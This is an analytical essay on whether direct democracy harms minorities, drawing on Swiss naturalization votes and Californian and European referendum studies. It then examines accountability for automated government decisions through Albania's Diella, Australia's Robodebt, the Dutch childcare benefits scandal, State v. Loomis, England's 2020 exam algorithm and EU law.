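Convincing evidence would have to compare voters and politicians making the same decision about the same kind of people. Hainmueller and Hangartner's *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?* (2019) studies a case that comes close to this.

### How Swiss courts took citizenship decisions away from voters

During the period studied, immigrants who wanted a Swiss passport had to live in the country for at least 12 years and then apply to their municipality. Federal and cantonal authorities checked their backgrounds, and the municipality interviewed them about their language skills, integration and finances. A local vote then decided the application, usually three to five years after submission.

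In the early 1990s, citizens cast that vote in about 79% of municipalities, and an elected council did in about 20%. Citizens usually voted by raising their hands at a local assembly. A small number of municipalities instead held secret ballots and sent every voter a leaflet describing each applicant.

In July 2003 the Swiss Federal Court ruled that these secret ballots violated the constitution. Rejected applicants have a right to appeal, so whoever rejects them must give reasons, which people voting in secret don't do. Municipalities with assemblies then tried to keep their system by treating concerns raised at the meeting as the reasons for a rejection. In 2004 the court found this constitutionally doubtful and said it would tolerate it only until municipalities and cantons had revised their procedures. Several cantons, including Bern, Vaud and Zurich, soon passed laws that gave the decision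 to councils. In all, about 600 municipalities had to switch.

Hainmueller and Hangartner collected data on about 1,400 municipalities from 1991 to 2009. Under direct votes, about 2 in 100 eligible foreigners became citizens each year. Switching to a council raised that rate by 1.22 percentage points, or about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 79%. The researchers estimate that without the change, about 12,000 fewer immigrants would have become citizens over five years in the municipalities that switched.

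### Why the change probably caused the increase

Places that hold referendums differ in other ways from places that don't, which makes simple comparisons unreliable. For example, few states in the American South let citizens put laws on the ballot, and the South also has a different history of race relations. If Southern states treat minorities differently from other states, the cause could be either their ballot rules or that history.

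Hainmueller and Hangartner instead compared each municipality with itself before and after the switch, and subtracted changes that affected the whole country. If the rate rose from 2% to 3.4% in a village that switched, and from 2% to 2.2% in villages that kept their system, the switch would account for 1.2 points of the first village's 1.4-point rise.

This method would still fail if municipalities had switched because they were already becoming more welcoming. But courts and cantons determined the timing, and naturalization rates in the municipalities that switched had followed the same trend as elsewhere for the previous five years. Immigrants could not have timed their applications to benefit from the switch, because they had applied years earlier. If two similar people in the same village had applied a few months apart, one might have faced the assembly and the other the council.

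The researchers also looked at people who had been married to a Swiss citizen for at least five years, who can use a separate procedure in which a federal office decides instead of the municipality. If immigrants in the municipalities that switched had become keener on citizenship, the naturalization rate through this procedure should have risen too, but it did not change.

The study counted new citizens, not the share of applications that succeeded, so councils could also have raised the rate by working through a backlog. But that would have caused a temporary jump, and the increase kept growing, to more than 100% within three years. Municipalities that did not switch saw no unusual rise, which is evidence against the possibility that the rulings made every municipality more careful. The case for a causal effect is therefore strong, and much stronger than in any other study of referendums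 and minorities discussed here.

### What Swiss voters did with information about applicants

An earlier study, *Who Gets a Swiss Passport?* (Hainmueller and Hangartner 2013), helps show who had been losing these votes. It covered 2,400 secret ballots on individual applicants in 44 municipalities between 1970 and 2003. The researchers had the same leaflets as the voters, so they could compare applicants who differed on paper only in their country of origin.

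An applicant's country of origin affected the vote more than anything else in the leaflets. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia received 13 to 15 percentage points more "no" votes than similar applicants from richer countries in northern and western Europe. This gap was about 40% of the average "no" vote, and it raised the probability of rejection by about 120% relative to the average. Applicants whose leaflet called them "perfectly fluent" in the local dialect gained no significant advantage. Voters relied on origin even though Swiss law forbids rejecting people because of where they come from, and they largely ignored the lawful grounds of poor language skills and poor integration.

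Some voters may have used origin to guess how well an applicant had integrated. Good jobs and education reduced the "no" vote for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants but made no difference for northern Europeans, which suggests that voters wanted extra proof from groups they doubted. Other voters seem to have disliked certain groups, since the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants was almost three times as large in the most xenophobic municipalities as in the least. Hainmueller and Hangartner attribute about 40% of the discrimination to guessing and 60% to dislike. In both cases, even fluent applicants lost votes because of their country of origin.

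The bias against Turkish and Yugoslav applicants grew after their numbers rose quickly in the 1990s, while the bias against southern Europeans faded as their share of immigrants fell.

### Why councils approved more applicants

Hainmueller and Hangartner think the councils behaved differently because many councillors, though about as prejudiced as their voters, had less freedom to act on their prejudice. A council that rejects someone must publicly state its reasons, which a court can review if the applicant appeals, while voters don't have to explain their decisions to anyone. It seems less likely that politicians were simply more tolerant than voters, because the same voters elected the councils, and the Swiss People's Party, the main anti-immigration party, held more council seats where it won more votes in federal elections.

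Several findings support this explanation. In interviews, 37 municipal secretaries, the officials who run local administration, discussed possible causes, and 25 of them said that the council's duty to justify a rejection played a major role. One said that councillors "cannot vote against Yugoslavian applicants on principle". The switch helped Turkish and Yugoslav applicants most and southern Europeans little or not at all. It had a large effect where the Swiss People's Party was strong and almost none where the party was weak. If councillors had simply been somewhat more tolerant than voters everywhere, the increase should have been similar in both kinds of place.

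The researchers also collected data on appeals in the cantons of Bern and Zurich from 2004 to 2010. Councils that had lost a high share of appeals one year naturalized more people the next, by about 40% of the average rate. Unsuccessful appeals had no such effect, so councils were not just trying to avoid paperwork. Where citizens still voted, successful appeals made no detectable difference, but this result rests on only 79 yearly observations from 35 municipalities, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

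Better information probably doesn't explain why councils approved more people. Voters in secret ballots had detailed leaflets, and assemblies could often question applicants in person. The switch to councils had a similar effect whether citizens had previously used secret ballots (about 80%) or met in assemblies (72%). A village assembly is not a carefully run citizens' jury, but the similarity is still a reason to doubt that discussion alone protects an unpopular group.

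Unlike the voters, the councils answered to what Bovens calls a forum. The forum that mattered here was a court, since answering to the electorate would not have helped the applicants, who were not yet citizens and could not vote.

### Why most minority voters won in California

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from California, where white voters could in theory have won every referendum. Hajnal, Gerber and Louch (2002), in *Minorities and Direct Legislation*, used exit polls from 1978 to 2000, in which voters reported how they had voted on 51 statewide propositions. The researchers estimated how often an otherwise typical voter from each group ended up on the winning side:

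| Voters | All propositions | Issues minorities called most important | Propositions that targeted minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 59% | 71% |
| Black | 60% | 59% | 64% |
| Asian American | 60% | 59% | 56% |
| Latino | 59% | 52% | 40% |

Across all propositions, the groups differed by only two or three points. The middle column covers education, crime, jobs, immigration and poverty, which minority voters had named as important issues in surveys. Latinos did somewhat worse than others on these but still won more often than they lost.

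The last column covers the few propositions that directly concerned racial and ethnic minorities, which Hajnal and colleagues put at less than 5% of the total. One of them, Proposition 187 of 1994, denied most public services to illegal immigrants and passed with the support of 63% of white voters and 23% of Latinos. Another, Proposition 209, ended affirmative action in public education, hiring and contracting. It passed although about three-quarters of Black and Latino voters and 61% of Asian Americans opposed it. The estimates in the table adjust for differences such as income and party. Without such adjustments, Latinos were on the winning side of minority-focused measures only 32% of the time, according to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC).

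Minority voters usually won because white voters rarely voted as a bloc. White voters split 61% to 39% on the average proposition, so other groups' votes could decide the result. White and Latino support differed by 10 points on average, while liberal and conservative support differed by 26. Because the majority kept changing, California's minorities were mostly not persistent minorities. But Hajnal and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the system guaranteed this. White voters could have regularly defeated the other groups, though on most questions they didn't want to.

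Winning more than half the time is also a low standard, because the winning side always contains most of the voters. Someone who flipped a coin on every proposition would win about half the time. A count of wins gives every proposition equal weight. A Latino mother could be on the winning side of nine measures about bonds and insurance, lose on a tenth that takes away her children's health care, and be recorded as winning 90% of the time.

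The California study shows that referendums on ordinary subjects seldom divide voters by race, which answers critics who judge the whole system by a few notorious votes. But the study cannot show whether California's legislature would have treated Latinos better on the measures they lost.

### Studies that count only votes about minority rights

Most researchers who have looked only at measures about minority rights report worse results for minorities. Gamble (1997), in *Putting Civil-Rights to a Popular Vote*, expected direct democracy to encourage majority tyranny because it lacks the filters of a representative system. She studied 74 American state and local votes between 1959 and 1993 and found that the majority used its power to restrict a minority's rights in more than three-quarters of them. Dyck and Lascher identified 15 California initiatives from 1946 to 2016 that aimed to restrict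 minority rights and only one that aimed to expand civil rights.

These counts show what campaigners put on the ballot and how people voted, but not whether legislatures would have done better. A state with a hostile electorate may well have a hostile legislature. Gamble's 74 votes would be much weaker evidence that direct votes are worse for minorities if legislators in those places would have passed three-quarters of the same restrictions themselves.

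In *Majority Rule*, Lewis (2008) compared US states that allow citizens to make laws directly with states that don't, across seven policies that included same-sex marriage bans, official English laws and hate crime laws. Minority rights tended to be at greater risk in states with direct democracy, but the size of the risk seemed to depend on how the public felt about the group. This comparison is better evidence than a count, though the two kinds of state differ in many other ways.

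In Switzerland, researchers can compare voters with politicians on the same measure, because parliament takes a position before a referendum. *Mehrheitstyrannei durch Volksentscheide?* (Vatter and Danaci, 2010) makes this comparison for all 193 federal and cantonal votes on minority rights between 1960 and 2007. Voters agreed with parliament in 77% of cases. They left the minority worse off than parliament wanted in 41 cases, or 21%, and better off in only three.

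Almost all of the harm came from refusing to extend rights, which happened in 39 of the 164 votes on new rights. When a measure would have taken rights away, voters protected minorities about as well as parliament did. The overall imbalance looks worse than it is because voters had many more chances to be less generous than parliament than to be more generous. When parliament proposes a new right, voters can only agree or do worse for the minority.

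The results also varied greatly between groups. Voters rejected 21 of 50 proposals to extend foreigners' rights that parliament had supported, but none of the proposals to help disabled or gay people. Of 16 cantonal votes on the rights of religious minorities, the 12 to recognize Christian or Jewish groups all passed. The other four failed after right-wing populist parties argued that they would benefit Muslims. In 2009, after the study period, 58% of voters approved a constitutional ban on building minarets, on a turnout of 54% (Moeckli 2011, *Of Minarets and Foreign Criminals*). Vatter and Danaci conclude that voters protect groups they regard as their own, such as Switzerland's French and Italian speakers, and are much less generous to groups that seem foreign.

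Anna Krämling's 2024 book found a similar pattern across Europe. She studied more than 500 national referendums held between 1990 and 2015, and explains the results in *Direct democratic votes can grant people whose voices are often overheard opportunities*, an interview with her publisher, Budrich. Both the measures that reached the ballot and those that passed helped oppressed groups more often than they harmed them. People with low incomes or little education could benefit, for example, but LGBTQ+ people, people without citizenship and politically disadvantaged groups lost more often. An earlier article from the same project, by Geißel, Krämling and Paulus, found that measures promoting equality succeeded slightly more often than measures against it.

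### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from which votes researchers include. Hajnal and colleagues included propositions on taxes, schools and the environment, where race made little difference to how people voted. Gamble included only civil rights measures, which are often proposed to restrict a group's rights. Both seem to be right about California, where Latino voters were on the winning side 59% of the time across all propositions and 40% of the time on those about minorities.

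Results also varied by minority group, with immigrants and others whom many voters see as outsiders doing worst in the Swiss, Californian and European studies. An average across all minorities hides this because it combines groups in very different political positions. Switzerland's French speakers can vote, have their own cantons and can bargain with other groups, while most of the Turkish residents in these studies had none of these advantages.

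Hainmueller and Hangartner think that votes on general policies would probably harm minorities even more than votes on individuals. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge an individual more kindly than the group that person belongs to, so a voter who would accept a Turkish neighbor might still vote to restrict Turkish immigration.

But this argument leaves out their own explanation of what protected applicants, which is that a council must justify each rejection to the applicant, and a court can check the reasons against the law. A legislature that raises a tax or bans minarets usually owes no such explanation to each person affected. If the duty to give reasons made councils fairer, moving a decision from voters to politicians should help less when the decision is a general law. Parliament's record in Vatter and Danaci's study suggests that it still helps somewhat, perhaps because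 committees hear from the people affected and members have to vote openly.

Matsusaka and the Swiss researchers can both be right. Representation alone did not protect Black citizens in the South, where elected legislatures passed Jim Crow laws. For decades the courts did little to stop those legislatures, and most Black citizens could not vote them out. Matsusaka's 2025 review still describes the evidence on minority rights as "limited and mixed", and notes that courts can strike down laws whether voters or legislatures made them. His description fairly summarizes the evidence on general laws. For decisions about individual members of an unpopular group, the Swiss evidence is clear enough to conclude that voters treated minorities worse than councils that had to explain their decisions.

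Comparisons between voters and legislatures also miss any new rights that legislators don't propose because they expect voters to reject them. Vatter and Danaci cite evidence that this has happened with religious minorities in Swiss cantons. They also cite a study of the 50 US states in the 1990s, which found that direct democracy weakened protection for minorities in conservative states and strengthened it in liberal ones. On this evidence, direct democracy moves policy toward what most voters want, so its effect on a minority depends on how those voters view that minority.

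### What carries over to frequent automated votes

The 60% figure describes one kind of decision in one country, so it does not carry over to automated voting. The reason behind it probably does, because automated voting would not by itself require voters to justify their decisions. An AI proxy could attach an explanation to each vote, but 3,000 private explanations would not give a court a single reason to review, and publishing them would end the secret ballot. A proxy trained on its owner's past votes would also learn the owner's prejudices. Trained on the Swiss ballots, it would have given weight to an applicant's country of origin and ignored her language skills.

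Voters made little use of the information in the Swiss leaflets, which is a reason to doubt proxy supporters' hope that better-informed votes would be fairer. Information does much more to help people who have misunderstood a question than to change the vote of someone who understands it and dislikes the applicant.

Automated referendums would also make it practical to vote on individual cases again. A town could ask residents every evening who should get public housing or which shop should receive a license. The evidence against direct votes is strongest for these decisions, so a state that adopted automated referendums should leave such cases to bodies that must give reasons. A referendum could still set the general rules for public housing.

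California's reassuring results depend partly on how rare hostile measures were. If 5% of measures target a minority, that minority faces one every two years in a state that votes on 10 measures a year, and 25 a year in a state that votes on 500. The share of hostile measures might also rise if AI made campaigns as cheap as Altman expects. But it could fall, because most of the 500 would probably concern routine matters on which people don't divide by race. No evidence shows which is more likely.

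A ballot measure against a minority can do damage even if it fails. Donovan (2013), in *Direct Democracy and Campaigns Against Minorities*, argues that an election for governor involves parties, personalities and many issues, while in a referendum on a group's rights voters are asked to judge the group. Donovan's *Campaigns for ballot initiatives on minority rights may increase animosity* used surveys from before and after the 2004 campaigns against same-sex marriage and found that the campaigns could stigmatize gay people. Referendums also give opponents a way to repeal rights that a minority has won in a legislature or a court. Repeating a failed repeal is expensive at present, but with automated votes opponents could try again every month, and the minority would have to win every time to keep its rights.

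Proxies could help minority citizens who are too busy to vote, but not foreigners who have no vote, and foreigners fared especially badly in both Switzerland and Europe as a whole. Giving every citizen a proxy might even widen the gap in political influence between citizens and the people without a vote whom their decisions affect.

Automated voting would also raise turnout, perhaps to nearly 100 percent, with uncertain effects. Vatter and Danaci cite a study of Swiss federal votes from 1981 to 1999 in which high turnout brought out a disproportionate number of right-wing conservatives, to the disadvantage of minorities. Those people voted because a campaign had stirred them up, whereas proxies would vote for everyone, including people who didn't care about the issue. The additional votes might therefore be more moderate than those of the extra Swiss voters.

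The safeguards that researchers recommend for ordinary referendums would still apply. Krämling favors court review of measures and a ban on votes that endanger basic rights. Merli (2020) argues in *Illiberal Direct Democracy* that a referendum's legal design can make it easier or harder to use against minorities. In the German states, constitutional courts review citizens' proposals before anyone votes on them. They stopped the only two state-level initiatives directed against a minority, both from campaigns to halt immigration in the late 1970s. Vatter and Danaci report that no state referendum between 1946 and 2008 restricted minority rights. But German states hold few referendums. A state with hundreds a year would have to appoint many more judges or limit the number of votes to what its courts could review.

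## Whether officials can be held to account for automated decisions

Swiss councils approved more immigrants for citizenship than voters did, largely because they had to give reasons that a court could check. A legislature can impose the same duty on an agency that uses software to make decisions, but the agency may not know the reasons, and its officials may blame the software or its supplier. Several governments have already had to answer for automated decisions that went wrong, and courts and official inquiries have recorded who forced a correction and who bore the consequences of the mistake. Albania's AI minister is better known than these cases, but it is less informative because there is no public evidence that it has decided any contracts.

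### Diella's title and its powers

On September 11, 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a new cabinet that included Diella, a chatbot. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) had built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and it had been on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, since January. Its new job was to end corruption in procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Rama promised that tenders would be "100% incorruptible" (Shehu, 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*). When Diella's avatar appeared on a screen in parliament a week later, opposition members shouted and banged their desks until the speaker suspended the debate.

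Enio Kaso, who helped build the system, described its planned role in WBUR's *The world has its first AI government official* (2025). It would draft a tender's terms, propose conditions for bidders, and estimate the highest price the state should pay. These tasks carry power because a condition that only one company can meet decides the winner before anyone bids. Kaso stressed that responsibility would stay with the person who accepted the system's suggestion.

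More than a year later, most of this is still a plan. In February 2026 Shehu described Diella as technically still a chatbot. That spring, according to Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike*, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of specifications for the AI procurement system and that the World Bank had approved them, so construction could begin. In November he presented a new model of centralized procurement, in which AI will analyze risks and prepare documents. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that work on the system was only then starting. The government's Media and Information Agency says that people will still make the decisions. Rama wants the reform finished in 2027.

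Diella currently helps people get official documents. A video message for the November launch credited it with more than 3 million interactions and a part in issuing over 160,000 electronically sealed documents, according to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. Although Diella has the title of minister, it does the useful work of a help desk and has none of a minister's powers.

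### Who answers for Diella

The president's decrees of September 2025 made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister". Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike out those words. They argued that the president had invented a new ministerial structure, given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor any law, and ignored the rules for appointing ministers.

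The court rejected the request on October 8, 2026, and published its reasons a month later. It did not rule on whether an AI could be a minister. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that the court found the decrees addressed one person and set no general rule, so it could not review them as it would a law. The members also lacked standing to bring a dispute over the division of powers, because none of their own powers was at stake.

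But the court did settle Diella's legal status in its reasons. It described Diella as a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and therefore neither a minister nor an institution. Using technology cannot create or transfer public power. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that whoever holds the power by law stays responsible for what they do with AI and cannot use the technology as an excuse. Agencies also need a clear legal basis, human oversight, and a way to suspend a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

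Two judges dissented, arguing that a minister has to be a human being who bears political and legal responsibility. They thought presenting Diella as a minister was more than a matter of image, because it conflicted with the laws on how the government is organized. The majority responded to the same worry by saying that Diella had never been a minister, which also leaves responsibility with a person.

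In principle, the official who approves a tender answers for that tender, and Rama answers for the system. It is less clear how this would work for a company that lost a bid because of a condition the AI had proposed. *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026) reported shortly before the ruling that no named person was legally responsible for Diella and that its role in tenders was still unclear. According to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), the government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable but has not fully explained how it will oversee tenders.

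As part of that investigation, a special anti-corruption court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest in December 2025. Prosecutors accuse the agency's then director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and they allege kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes. Courts have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. IntelliNews, drawing on reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that nobody had yet been indicted and that the contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

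In an interview quoted by Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), Rama argued that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, but the people who run it can have friends. AKSHI, which built Diella, is under the prime minister's authority, as Tirana Times points out, so Rama both oversees the agency and answers for what Diella does. Prosecutors have still been able to pursue the people involved. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, is also suing the government, AKSHI, a private company and Rama for €1 million. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let her case go ahead.

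### How Robodebt turned yearly incomes into debts

Australia's automated system for identifying welfare debts, which became known as Robodebt, did have power over people. Welfare claimants reported their income every two weeks, and each payment depended on what they had earned in that fortnight. From 2015 the government compared these reports with tax records, which usually gave only a total for a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt divided that total evenly across the fortnights. When the average differed from the income a claimant had reported, the claimant had to prove the average wrong, sometimes with payslips from years before. If they could not, the government used the average to calculate a debt.

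Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, or A$26,000, then lost her job and claimed unemployment benefit for the other half. She correctly reported no income while she was claiming. Her average income over the year's 26 fortnights was A$1,000 a fortnight, enough to cancel nearly all of her benefit at the rates of the time. The government would have asked her to repay almost everything it had paid her, although she had been entitled to all of it.

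For years, officials had used tax records to look for discrepancies, but they had usually checked with employers before demanding money. Under Robodebt, claimants had to do that checking themselves. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, an official inquiry that reported in 2023, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department accepted his decision in that case but went on averaging in others. It did not appeal, so no higher court considered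 the question, and other claimants could not cite his reasoning because the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level.

The scheme stopped in November 2019, more than three years after its full launch, when Victoria Legal Aid brought a case on behalf of a claimant, Deanna Amato. The government conceded that her debt was unlawful. A class action then won interest on the money people had repaid, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. Tribunal members, journalists and an ombudsman had raised problems earlier, but it took a court case that the government could not quietly settle to end the scheme.

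Few of the people responsible faced serious consequences. In 2024 an Australian Public Service Commission inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times. Penalties for those still employed included reprimands, fines and demotion, but the two most senior, both former heads of department, had already left and could not be penalised. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it, but reversed that decision in 2025. No minister lost office over the scheme while the government that created it was in power. Voters removed that government in 2022, but a general election is a poor way to punish a single scheme because voters are also judging everything else the government has done.

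### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents receive a benefit that covers part of the cost of childcare, and they pay the rest themselves. For years the tax authority, which runs the benefit, made parents return the entire year's benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their full share. This became known as the all-or-nothing rule. For example, a mother who received €9,000 and paid €900 of her €1,000 share might have to repay all €9,000. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros, and the authority often refused them a payment plan because it considered them fraudsters.

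From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning AI model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax authority's use of applicants' nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. It later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which one part of the state paid to another. In *Xenophobic Machines*, published in 2021, Amnesty International reported that the officials who examined a flagged application received no information about why the model had flagged it.

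Correction took even longer than in Australia. The national ombudsman condemned the treatment of one large group of parents in August 2017. A few months earlier, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, had written a memo saying that the agency had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors did not act on it, and parliament did not see it for years. Parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. The journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis of *Trouw* and Pieter Klein of RTL Nieuws kept publishing their findings, while the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding documents.

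Parents who appealed lost because judges thought the law left no room for leniency. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for most of a decade and abandoned it only in October 2019. A parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, *Unprecedented Injustice*, blamed the legislature and the judges as well as the tax authority. Early estimates put the number of victims at about 26,000 parents. By 2025 the state had recognized more than 40,000, each entitled to at least €30,000 in compensation.

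Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned over the report in January 2021, the heaviest political sanction in any of these cases. But Rutte's party came first in the election about two months later, and he remained prime minister. A junior finance minister had resigned in 2019, and a former junior finance minister left the cabinet shortly before it resigned. Prosecutors decided not to charge anyone at the tax authority.

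The ruinous debts in the Dutch case came from a rule that can be stated in one sentence, and Robodebt's error was a simple division that anyone could check. Danaher's argument about algocracy would suggest that the harm came from software nobody could understand, a description that partly fits the Dutch risk model. In both countries, anyone who looked hard could find a clear explanation of the method, but this did not help people who had no way to get the method changed. Officials also concealed advice that they were breaking the law, which publishing the software's code would not have revealed.

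Automation still made the Australian scheme worse. A caseworker who averaged incomes by hand would have harmed some people, but could not have matched Robodebt's pace. At its peak, the scheme sent about as many letters in a week as officials had previously handled in a year. A caseworker might also have noticed that people kept bringing in payslips that disproved the result.

### A secret score in a Wisconsin court

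Secrecy was the central issue in *State v. Loomis*. Police arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse, Wisconsin. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court's report on him included scores from the COMPAS program, which rated him at high risk of reoffending. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

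Loomis wanted to know how the program weighed his answers, but its maker refused to disclose this because it was a trade secret. Loomis argued that a sentence based on a secret calculation denied him due process, and that the program's use of gender was improper. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had given other reasons that would have supported the same sentence. But it required that judges see written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that scores describe groups of offenders rather than individuals, and that some studies had raised concerns about how the program rated minorities. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

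The requirement that judges give reasons besides the score offers defendants real protection, because a higher court can assess whether those reasons are sound. The warnings offer much less. A judge who reads that a score may be unreliable still does not know how unreliable it is, or whether to adjust it upward or downward for a particular defendant. Loomis could show that his age was recorded wrongly, if it was, but not that the program gave age too much weight, which might have mattered more.

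### How students overturned an algorithm in four days

When Covid-19 forced England to cancel school exams in 2020, the exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each student's grade and rank the students in every subject. Ofqual then used an algorithm to keep grades in line with earlier years. For most classes, the algorithm calculated how many of each grade a school should receive, based mainly on its results in that subject over the previous three years and on the current students' earlier exam results. It then assigned those grades to students in the order their teachers had ranked them.

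A student at a school that rarely got top grades could therefore be denied one, however good her own work was. In very small classes the model relied on teachers' predictions, which tended to be generous. Private schools had more of these classes, and their share of top grades rose more than twice as much as at comprehensive schools.

On August 13, 2020, students learned their A-level results, which decide university places. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of teachers' predictions. Students protested outside the Department for Education, some chanting against the algorithm. On August 17 the government gave way and let students have their teacher's grade if it was higher. Scotland had abandoned a similar method the week before. By the end of the month the head of Ofqual had resigned and the prime minister had removed the department's top civil servant. The education secretary, Gavin Williamson,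 kept his job for another year.

Ofqual had been more open than any of the other agencies. It consulted the public in the spring and published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day. The students won for other reasons. Hundreds of thousands of them received their results on the same morning, could compare them with what their teachers had expected, and had parents who voted. Robodebt's letters reached people separately over several years, and many recipients assumed that they had made a mistake or were ashamed to mention it. This probably explains much of why the students won in four days while Robodebt's recipients waited more than three years. Public protest is therefore a poor safeguard for people who are scattered, poor or unpopular.

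### Whether human reviewers catch errors

Kaso, the Albanian court and the Wisconsin judges all relied on the same safeguard, a person who makes the final decision. In a 2022 article, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, compared what 41 policies that called for human oversight expected of people with research on how people behave. Most of the evidence suggested that people cannot do what the policies ask. They tend to defer to a program when they should not, and they are often wrong when they overrule it.

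Green's second criticism is that a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. A government can adopt a flawed program that it would not let decide alone if an official signs each result. That official then takes the blame for the designers' errors. Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm's use.

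The Polish clerks questioned the program's result in fewer than one case in a hundred. If the program had been wrong in five cases in a hundred, they would have missed more than four-fifths of its errors, even if every objection had been justified.

Later research mostly supports Green about discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, published by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in 2025, reports an experiment in which about 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. Their own biases also affected their decisions, so human review did not reliably remove the AI's unfairness and sometimes added to it. The participants worked in business and made simulated decisions, whereas officials have a legal duty to treat everyone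 equally. But officials, too, seldom see enough cases side by side to notice a pattern.

The evidence from a real court is more favorable to judges. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, published in 2025 by Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues, reports an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomized whether the judge saw a program's risk assessment of a newly arrested person. Seeing it did not detectably improve decisions about cash bail, so it is unclear why the court needed the program. But following the program's recommendations alone would generally have led to worse decisions than the judge's. The judge seems to have kept an independent view, as the court in *Loomis* assumed judges would.

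Child protection provides the best evidence that reviewers can catch errors. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners use a risk score to help decide whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. The screeners had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt the score.

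The Dutch officials knew that a model had flagged an application as suspicious, but not why, and they worked in an agency that presumed fraud. A reviewer is useful when she has information the program doesn't have, enough time to consider it, and no reason to fear disagreeing. An agency could measure how well its reviewers catch errors by slipping cases with known errors into their work, as airports do with baggage screeners. Without some such test, an agency that requires a human to approve every decision has somebody to blame for errors but can't tell whether its reviewers are catching them.

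### What European law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the main law on automated public decisions that is already fully in force. Article 22 keeps the 1995 directive's right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for contracts and consent, but governments mostly rely on a third exception, which allows such decisions when a law authorizes them and includes suitable safeguards. A benefits office may therefore decide claims by software alone if a law permits this and protects claimants.

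Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have closed loopholes. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, about a German credit agency, the court held that producing a score can count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies heavily on it. A government agency therefore cannot escape Article 22 by having an official approve whatever the score suggests. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result, and that a complicated formula isn't enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Loomis would have had a stronger case under that rule, although a separate EU law governs data in criminal proceedings.

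The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, will add duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits, grade students or help judges. Public bodies that use them will have to:

- assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, who can override or stop the system;
- assess the likely effects on people's fundamental rights before first use;
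- register the system in an EU database, part of which the public can read; and
- explain the AI's role to a person whom a decision has seriously affected, if that person asks.

The Act also requires providers to design systems so that overseers can stay aware of their own tendency to trust the output too much, which addresses part of Green's criticism. It does not require anyone to prove that the oversight catches errors. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for most such systems. As of December 2026, claimants must rely mainly on the GDPR and on the older duty to give reasons under national administrative law.

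A gap in what the Act covers matters more than the delay. The Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their results, and its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A European version of Robodebt, which averaged a year's income over 26 fortnights, would probably fall outside it. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule probably would too, though not the model that chose whom to check. The GDPR does cover simple programs, but a claimant who received a full explanation of a cruel rule could still have to repay the money.

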